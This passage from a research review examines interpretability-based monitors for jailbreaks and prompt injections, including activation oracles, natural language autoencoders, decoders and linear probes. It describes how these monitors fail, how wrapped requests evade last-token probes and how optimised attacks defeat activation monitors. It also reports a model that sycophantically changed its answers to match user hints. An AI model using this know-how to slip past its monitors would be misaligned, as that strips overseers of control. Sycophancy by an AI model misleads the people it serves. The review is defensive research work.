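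Li and colleagues also did the reverse. They trained a decoder on facts about fantasy people, then gave it activations from an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on those facts. The activations should not have contained these people's attributes, but the decoder still named the ones it had been taught 12% to 45% of the time. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values in this test.

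These results cover one way of training a decoder, on models of about 8 billion parameters. Activation oracles, which are trained on far more varied data, did somewhat better on facts about invented people. Li and colleagues don't rule out that decoders can provide real insight, but argue that we need controlled tests to know when they do.

A jailbreak monitor could be misled in the same way. A decoder built from Llama has Llama's tendency to refuse certain requests. If an operator asks it whether the assistant will refuse, it could answer from that tendency and usually be right about ordinary Llama. But it would then be wrong about a copy of Llama whose safety training someone had removed, where a warning would be most useful.

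### Activation oracles on safety tasks

*Activation Oracles* reported good results on tasks unlike the training data. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models on a new set of tasks and found them hard to use without further work.

The oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong. When the researchers pushed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up. For example, while the subject model was working out how many ways there are to arrange plates in a circle, an oracle described it as arranging the letters of "BANANA". Both problems are about counting arrangements, so the oracle had only the general topic right. An oracle is also well practised at text inversion, because it is trained mostly to predict tokens near an activation.

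The researchers therefore designed three tasks in which recovering nearby text wouldn't help. The oracles performed at or near chance on all three.

**Arithmetic.** The oracle had to predict the answer to a problem before the subject model had written any of it. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the right answer was 138 or −8369. A bias towards these numbers may have hidden a weak ability to predict the right answer, but the researchers didn't test this thoroughly.

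In a test of sycophancy, Qwen3-32B changed its answer when the user hinted at a preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle used the activations on the model's full response to distinguish these cases from honest ones, with an AUROC of 0.60. There were only ten prompts of each kind, so the standard error is about 0.13, and the oracle could be no better than chance or a moderately good detector. A linear probe scored 0.77, but it was tested on its own training examples.

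The subject model worked on problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary fact, such as the length of a swimming pool. The researchers found 54 short stretches of neutral text, such as "No, because it's a", that fit either kind of problem, and gave the oracle only the activations on those words. The oracle classified the complete and incomplete versions identically in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of the cases where nothing was.

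The last task is the most relevant to jailbreaks, because the words stay the same while the context changes the state the model should be in. But the researchers can't be certain that the activations they used contained the relevant information. A probe on the same tokens would help show whether the oracle missed the information or the activations didn't contain it.

In a fourth task, which looked more promising at first, the oracle had to explain why a reasoning model was about to backtrack, using only the activations around a word like "Wait". About 10% of its answers were specific and correct, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed cases where a language model could have answered from the preceding text. They then put a different mistake in the earlier reasoning but kept the words whose activations the oracle read. In 15 such cases, whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly,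 it repeated a keyword from just before the unchanged words.

The oracles also failed a test of whether they needed activations. Qwen3 models often withhold information about topics that are censored in China, and the researchers asked an oracle what the model was withholding. An ordinary copy of Qwen that received only the text did about as well on most prompts. On some prompts, the oracle revealed more when it received no activations. It had already learned the facts in training, and its fine-tuning seems to have made it less likely to withhold them.

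The oracle succeeded on some tests. When the researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to the subject model's activations, the oracle detected it before the text visibly changed. It also predicted neighbouring tokens better than a text-only model did, though this is close to its training task. Given four possible reasons for a change in reasoning, it chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a model that received only the text at that point. However, there were only 15 questions, so the difference is three answers.

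*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* counts the results as real evidence against using the released oracles as general safety tools, but considers the limitations fixable. The oracles that Bauer and colleagues trained are already less vague, but only marginally more capable.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) shows that fine-tuning can also make an oracle unable to report particular concepts that are still present in the activations.

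### False claims in NLA descriptions

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) make things up even though they aren't prompted with a question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this by splitting NLA descriptions into separate claims about the text the subject model was reading and having Claude Haiku 4.5 check each one.

Claims about the general theme were true more often than specific ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64% of thematic claims were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of those that gave other details. Most false claims were related to the text. For example, a description for a passage about Korean historical records mentioned a famous royal chronicle that did not appear in the passage.

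The share of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, but true claims were more likely than false ones to also appear in the descriptions of earlier tokens. On average, deleting true claims from a description also worsened the reconstructed activation more than deleting false ones did, but the difference was too noisy to reliably show whether any single claim was true.

This check covers only claims about the input text. An operator can compare "the user is asking about explosives" with the prompt, but has no record of the model's thinking to compare with "the assistant plans to comply." Claims of this second kind may be less accurate than thematic ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tests they used to track how informative the descriptions were. Those tests can therefore show that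 an NLA is improving, but not that it detects anything a reader of the text would miss.

Their steering experiments are better evidence that the descriptions relate to the model's computation. In one, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system message contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with the edit, as they had done with the rabbit couplet. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and random steering had less effect. The NLA could have recovered the formula from the prompt, but it still described something that influenced the model's answer.

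An NLA's descriptions may partly reflect its early training instead of the model's activations, because both halves of an NLA first learn from summaries that another model wrote. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by changing the summaries. In one version, every summary ended with the statement that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence from all descriptions within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping to rebuild the activation. When the researchers instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries, references to it dropped to 0.6% of descriptions within 200 steps.

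False summaries had a more lasting effect. The researchers asked Claude for false statements related to each text and trained an NLA on them. It ended up explaining 68% of the variance in the activations, almost as much as the 70% for an NLA trained on normal summaries. But a judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA, whose rate had been 21% before reinforcement learning.

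Both NLAs could therefore rebuild activations well from descriptions that were almost entirely wrong, perhaps partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last words of the text correctly. An NLA trained only on the part of each summary about the last token explained 67% of the variance, so that part may be nearly all the reconstructor needs.

These were small NLAs with limited training data. The one for Opus 4.6 was much more truthful, although it explained less of the variance (61%). This suggests that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to whether a description is true. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports more encouraging results from changing the method, including extensions that reduce false claims and let an NLA use several layers and token positions. It also reports that long training can make an NLA worse at some auditing tasks after an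 initial improvement.

### Training a decoder not to invent things

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method that addresses invented content by separating two jobs that other decoders do in one step. One model, the inverter, reconstructs the source text from the activation of its last token, without receiving any question about the text. A separate model then answers questions using only the reconstruction, so an operator can see what the answer is based on.

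The inverter first learns to reproduce the text token by token. This treats every token as equally important, so Zhao and colleagues add a second stage called preference training. The inverter makes eight attempts at each text, and each attempt gets a score

R = 0.35G + 0.35D + 0.30A

G and D measure whether another model can use the attempt to answer questions about the gist and the details, respectively. A measures how well the names and numbers in the attempt match those in the original, with penalties for both missing and extra ones. Training then makes better attempts more likely relative to worse ones. Fine-tuning on the better attempts alone barely helped, so comparing good and bad attempts seems to matter.

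Zhao and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of text that weren't in its training data: 250 harmful requests with no jailbreak wrapper and 250 one-sentence summaries of patients. The activations came from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table also includes UAV, another decoder that answers questions directly, and two reference points that don't use activations.

| What the answer is based on | Intent of harmful request | Category of harm | Invented patient names |
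|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| LatentQA decoder | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Activation oracle | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| UAV | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Inverter before preference training | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Inverter after preference training | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| The original text | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

The new method invents far fewer names, but it rarely gets them right. It named the patient correctly 3% of the time, compared with 1% to 9% for the other decoders. For a monitor, leaving out a detail is usually better than making one up. Preference training doesn't explain the improvement, because the rate of invented names was even lower before that stage. The improvement probably comes from reconstructing the text first, or from allowing the second model to say that the answer isn't there. Preference training did help the method identify the intent of harmful requests,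 but it made other details less accurate. Accuracy on the patient's sex fell from 0.96 to 0.70, which is what one gets without any input.

The method is also explicitly designed for text inversion, not for reporting how Llama interpreted the request. Its output is easier to check than that of a decoder that mixes recovered text with guesses, because the operator can compare the reconstruction with the prompt. But an operator who has the prompt can skip the reconstruction and use the original text, which gave the best scores for both intent and category.

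Torrielli and colleagues checked whether an oracle's repeated answers agree, but this doesn't solve the problem either, because a decoder that only copied the prompt would also give consistent answers.

### The same text in different models

The strongest reply to the text-inversion objection comes from an experiment that kept the text the same. In their study of NLA descriptions, Torrielli and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models, twelve in all. Each copy was trained to hint at one secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever stating it. They gave the models prompts that asked for the secret but contained none of the three words.

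The NLAs had been trained on the original models and stayed unchanged. The chat markers and the user's message were identical across the three copies of each model. The descriptions named the copy's own secret word at 12% to 25% of these positions, and one of the other copies' words at no more than 2.8%. If the NLAs had only been restating the text, their descriptions would have been the same for all three copies.

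General knowledge can't explain the difference either, since the same NLA described all three copies of a model. So NLAs can report something about a model that isn't in its prompt, even after fine-tuning has changed the model. The secret-word results for activation oracles are similar evidence, because the secret word wasn't in the prompt either.

This is hard to reconcile with the missing-information test, where identical words produced almost identical answers. The tests used different decoders, which may be part of the explanation. They also varied the subject models' states in different ways. Fine-tuning a model to think about one word probably leaves a strong trace in its activations on almost any prompt, while a missing fact in a maths problem may only slightly affect the activations for a phrase like "No, because it's a". Llama's state when it is about to comply with a jailbreak could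 resemble either case, so success with secret words doesn't show whether a decoder can read that state.

### Three checks on the PCD's jailbreak result

The predictive concept decoder (PCD) named the harmful action in half of its answers on the dream wrapper. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* recommends two standard ways to check results like this one, removing the activations and using tasks that control for text inversion. A third check is a text-only baseline like the one Li and colleagues used.

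One way to check is to remove the activations. The decoder gets the same question, but its list of features is empty or comes from an unrelated prompt. Any correct answers must then come from the question or the decoder's own knowledge. Huang and colleagues didn't include this check when they compared methods on jailbreaks. It probably wouldn't have changed the conclusions much, because the test covered 50 different actions, and a decoder that always answered "build a bomb" would be right for only one of them, or 2%. In the test by Zhao and colleagues, a model with no input identified the intent of only 7% of harmful requests.

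The check would be more useful for the PCD's claim about legal liability, where the question itself may suggest the answer.

Huang and colleagues partly checked what can be learned from the text alone, since two of their baselines gave Llama the jailbreak prompt without its answer. But these baselines compare the PCD with Llama's account of its own thoughts, not with what a reader could learn from the text.

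A separate model reading only the dream wrapper prompt could probably have named the harmful action almost every time. The prompt gives the action as the title of a lesson on a blackboard, in words such as "how to build a bomb". It also says that the student wakes up at the end and realises that the steps were "illegal and evil". When Zhao and colleagues gave a model the original text of plain harmful requests, it identified the intent of 99%. The PCD's 50% is better than what Llama could report about itself, but probably well below what a model could achieve from the text alone.

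The jailbreak experiment had no pairs of cases with the same words but different internal states. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues added different concepts to Llama's activations on the same message, "Hi.", and the PCD named many of them. This shows that a PCD can report things that aren't in the prompt, but not that it does so when it answers questions about jailbreaks.

One test would be to run the same jailbreaks through ordinary Llama and a copy fine-tuned to refuse them, then ask the decoder whether the assistant is about to explain or refuse. If its answers differed between the models, the difference couldn't have come from the prompt. The same decoder would have to be used for both models, because the answers of a decoder built from the refusing copy might reflect its own training to refuse.

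The word game allows a simpler test. Its prompt assigns parts of the action to three placeholders, Word1, Word2 and Word3, and later asks for instructions on "how to" do Word1 plus Word2 plus Word3. Researchers could give the decoder only the features from the placeholders in that later request, where the text doesn't name the action. If the decoder still named it, Llama must have carried the words forward to those tokens, and the decoder would be reporting a step in Llama's processing.

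## Do the detectors work on prompts unlike those they were built on?

Researchers often test a detector by pooling several collections of prompts and holding back a random share for the test. Each collection then supplies both training and test prompts, so a detector can score well by learning to tell the collections apart. If the harmless prompts were all office emails and the jailbreaks all came from one website, a probe that responds to email formatting would separate the two groups almost perfectly, but it would miss a jailbreak written as an email.

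In *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes for malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the datasets they were trained on, but 15 to 99 percentage points less accurate on other datasets.

### Holding out a whole dataset

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this shortcut. With K datasets, a researcher trains K detectors. Detector i trains on every dataset except D_i, and its test uses only D_i:

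score_i = performance on D_i of the detector trained on all datasets except D_i

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this test to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, but also bare harmful requests, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so a detector can often get the label right just by recognising the dataset. A classifier using SAE features correctly identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

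Fomin trained linear probes on four models and compared their AUROC under the two kinds of test.

| Subject model | Random split | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

AUROC can't be computed on a dataset of only malicious prompts, so the right-hand column pools the predictions of all the detectors for a model. Some of the drop could come from differences in scale between the detectors' scores. That would still matter to an operator, who has to set a threshold before new prompts arrive.

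The averages hide large differences between datasets. With one fixed threshold, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the instructions in one harmless dataset and 17.4% of the emails in another. An operator who had measured the false positive rate only on the instructions would get roughly 40 times that rate on email.

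SAE features did worse than raw activations on Llama, with a held-out AUROC of 0.838. On Gemma, though, the SAE classifier was 76.2% accurate and the raw probe 68.3%. This is one of the few results in favour of SAE features, but it may have more to do with thresholds than with the features. The raw probe ranked prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.920, so its low accuracy suggests that the fixed threshold was in the wrong place.

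Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight in training. None raised performance by more than 0.7 percentage points. One remedy removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identify a prompt's dataset. This lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify datasets apparently overlap with those that indicate harm, which makes it hard to remove the former without damaging the latter.

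### Comparison with guard models

Guard models are separate language models that classify text. Fomin compared the Llama probe with two of them and with Llama itself, which he asked to judge whether each prompt was safe. For each comparison, he set the probe's threshold to match the other model's false positive rate on harmless datasets.

| Detector | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Injections in outside text caught |
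|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% |

The probe caught almost twice as many jailbreaks as Llama Guard at a 3% false positive rate. At 0.4%, which is closer to what a busy service needs, it caught less than half as many as Prompt Guard. The comparison may favour the guard models, because Fomin held each dataset out of the probe's training but could not control what the guard models were trained on.

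The judge's results also depended on its instructions. Across four versions of the instructions, it caught between 11% and 93% of the injections, and the version that caught the most also flagged 18.9% of the harmless prompts.

### Weighting features by their stability

Leave-one-dataset-out testing also shows which features a classifier uses as shortcuts. Let w_j be the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on all the datasets, and let w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ be its weight when dataset i is left out. Fomin defines the feature's retention as

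r_j = min over i of w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j

and limits it to the range from 0 to 2. If a feature has a weight of 2.0, and leaving out any one dataset never lowers it below 1.8, its retention is at least 0.9. If the weight drops to 0.2 without the email dataset, its retention is 0.1, which suggests that the classifier was using the feature to recognise those emails.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama, 14 had a retention below 0.5. Six of these were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so checking which features are more active on attacks would not have identified these six as shortcuts. On Gemma, 22 of the top 50 had a retention below 0.5. The share of features counted as shortcuts depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it ranges from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

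To explain an alarm, one would normally rank the features by their contribution to the score, z_j w_j. Fomin multiplies this by the retention:

stability-weighted contribution = z_j w_j r_j

Suppose an email-formatting feature contributes 6 and has a retention of 0.1, while a feature for "ignore your safety rules" contributes 3 and has a retention of 0.9. Multiplying each contribution by its retention gives 0.6 and 2.7, so the second feature now ranks first.

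The weighting changed which features ranked in the top 20 on 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for those that replaced them. The formula largely guarantees this, so it doesn't show that the new explanations are better, and Fomin has not yet had people evaluate them. One of his unweighted examples does show why a filter is needed, because the prompt was a role-play in plain English asking about energetic materials, but the third-largest contribution came from a feature labelled as non-English text or encoding.

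If the texts that activate an unstable feature are all emails, the operator knows what the artefact is and can add harmless and malicious emails to the training data. One could also measure the stability of a raw probe's weights, but learning that the weight on entry 1,207 of the activation vector is unstable wouldn't reveal what the probe had picked up.

Identifying the unstable features helps with diagnosis, but removing them hardly affects detection. On Llama, setting all 14 to zero lowered the average AUROC on datasets with both kinds of prompt from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features took over their role, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop on held-out datasets.

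Weighting also means that the contributions no longer add up to the classifier's score. If email formatting really did set off the alarm, the weighted list would obscure the cause. An operator could check both the weighted and unweighted lists and distrust an alarm that depends mostly on unstable features.

A useful feature can also have low retention. Password-extraction attempts come almost entirely from one dataset, which accounts for six of the shortcuts. A feature that correctly detects these attempts would lose much of its weight without that dataset because the classifier would have few other examples to learn from.

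### What a last-token probe misses

Changing the text around a harmful request can be enough to defeat a probe, even if the request stays the same. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested probes modelled on SafeSwitch. SafeSwitch reads the activation at a prompt's last token and, if it looks unsafe, switches on a component that makes the model refuse, so the component stays off when the probe misses a jailbreak.

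The probes were trained on bare harmful requests and harmless prompts, but no jailbreaks. Doda tested them on new harmful requests and on 900 prompts made by putting those requests into jailbreak templates. He also used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that touch on dangerous subjects.

| Subject model | Bare requests caught | Wrapped requests caught | Wrapped requests caught by a wider probe | XSTest prompts flagged |
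|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 78.0% | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 87.6% | 32.5% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 55.7% | 36.0% |

The XSTest column, like the first two, shows results for the original probes. Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but these probes already flag about a quarter to a third of the XSTest prompts.

The original probes reduce each activation to 64 numbers before classifying it, which might have been too few to capture what changes in a jailbreak. Doda therefore widened the probes in steps to 1,024 numbers. The widest did somewhat better on Llama, about the same on Mistral and worse on OLMo3.

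He then measured how much of the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless training prompts lies within the 64 directions the original probe uses. On Llama, these directions captured 3.5% of the difference's squared length. Since 64 random directions out of 4,096 would capture about 1.6%, the probe misses nearly all of this difference. A wider probe can use more directions, but it can't learn which ones to use without jailbreaks in its training data.

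Doda next ran the same probes on earlier tokens. He could locate the original words of the request in 87 of Llama's 250 missed jailbreaks, and in all 87 the probe crossed its threshold on at least one of those words. The highest score on the request averaged 0.998, versus 0.174 at the last token. Mistral and OLMo3 showed the same pattern.

The probe was trained only on last tokens, so a high score at any other token may mean very little. The highest score on Llama's XSTest prompts also averaged 0.998, and an alarm based on the highest score flagged all of these prompts in all three models. The scores therefore may not show that the probe detects the harm at the request and no longer detects it by the end.

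Better evidence comes from a model of how the activations change over the user's message. Doda compressed each token's activation to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as a series of moves between a few unobserved states. One was fitted to bare harmful requests and the other to harmless prompts. For a message with compressed activations z₁, …, z_T, the score is

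s = (1/T) [log p_harm(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z₁, …, z_T)]

A positive score means the sequence looks more like a harmful request. With a threshold chosen on the training data, the method caught 97% to 98% of the wrapped requests and flagged 6% to 15% of XSTest prompts. Earlier tokens therefore contain information that the last-token probe misses. But none of the harmless test prompts used a jailbreak template, so the score may partly reflect the template. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool, not a detector to deploy.

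In an older paper, *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) got better results from probes. They also trained their probes without jailbreaks, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the better ones usually caught at least 90% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. However, their best probes read the model's answer rather than the end of a wrapped prompt. All these tests use fixed sets of prompts, but attackers who optimise against an activation monitor can defeat it, whether it uses probes or SAE features.

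### Which tokens should a decoder or an SAE read?

Detectors that read only the last token are fragile even when nobody is attacking them. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each message, mostly near the end. At a 1% false positive rate, a last-token probe's recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. A more complex classifier on the same token lost just as much recall, while probes trained on all the tokens lost at most half a percentage point.

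The best token to probe also depends on the attack. In Fomin's tests on Llama, moving the probe from the end of the user's message to the last token before the answer raised recall on HarmBench from 42.8% to 65.0%, but cut it from 71.4% to 29.1% on a set of injections hidden in emails.

An SAE-based detector should therefore pool features over the whole message, as long as the classifier is trained on the pooled features and the operator sets the threshold using harmless prompts of similar length. Pooling can otherwise cause false alarms. *SALLIE* (2026), a detector for jailbreaks and prompt injections, flagged more than 80% of harmless text prompts when it used the average activation over all tokens instead of the last token's activation.

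A decoder should also get the activations at the request's tokens, not just the last activation, although text inversion is easiest at those tokens. To learn how the subject model has interpreted the request, an operator would also need to question the decoder about later tokens alone. The PCD's awareness rates don't show which tokens its answers depended on.

Another option is to add a short fixed text after the user's message and read the activation at the end of it. David and colleagues did this, then discarded the text so that it couldn't affect the model's answer. With this change, typing errors lowered the single-token probe's recall by only 0.6 points. On held-out datasets with both kinds of prompt, its recall rose from 38.9% to 47.2%. A decoder or an SAE could read the same token, but David and colleagues tested only probes.

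### New questions and new attacks

The added text can also contain an instruction, and its wording can affect how many attacks the probe catches. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), one version told the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, and another told it to use the meaningless labels A and B. On held-out datasets, the probe on Llama had almost the same AUROC with both, 0.936 and 0.934, up from 0.898 without added text. But at a 1% false positive rate, its recall averaged about 51% with the meaningful labels, 22% with A and B, and 31% without added text. On Qwen, the wording made little difference.

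Decoders are at least as sensitive to wording. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The model usually recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Jo took 16 such responses and gave an activation oracle the activations from the start of the recommendation itself, which should have made the task easy. The number of correct answers depended on the question:

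- "What answer is this model going to give?" got 2.
- "What is the model recommending?" got 7.
- "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" got 11.

On unrelated prompts, the oracle answered "drive" to the same question in 19 of 23 clear cases, so a general bias toward "walk" doesn't explain the last result. The sample is small and the task has nothing to do with jailbreaks, but the same checks apply to jailbreak detection. If a decoder reports no harm, the operator needs to know that the same wording works on a known jailbreak and what the decoder tends to answer when there is nothing to find.

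Some evidence suggests that decoders can handle new kinds of data. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on seven classification datasets left out of training, including news topics and language identification. They found that the training generalized to these datasets, while untrained copies of the model scored close to chance. The evidence is less encouraging for jailbreaks, because the PCD's awareness varied widely between wrappers.

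Training a decoder further on the subject model's activations doesn't always help. Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned models for the secret-word task, then trained oracles on those models' activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret word, and to 35% for those trained on models with the same word, although probes could still find the word inside the oracle. The differences were smaller for models that refused to discuss the word. A developer who retrains a decoder after each update to the subject model should therefore check each time that it still reports the harms it is meant to catch.

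No one has run a leave-one-dataset-out test of the PCD or the activation oracles on jailbreaks. In such a test, researchers would train a decoder on several families of wrapper and withhold another, with harmful and harmless requests in each. They would fix the question and the threshold before using the withheld family, then report recall and false positives for it separately. The PCD experiment also doesn't show how well a decoder handles jailbreaks in other languages or requests spread over several turns of a conversation.
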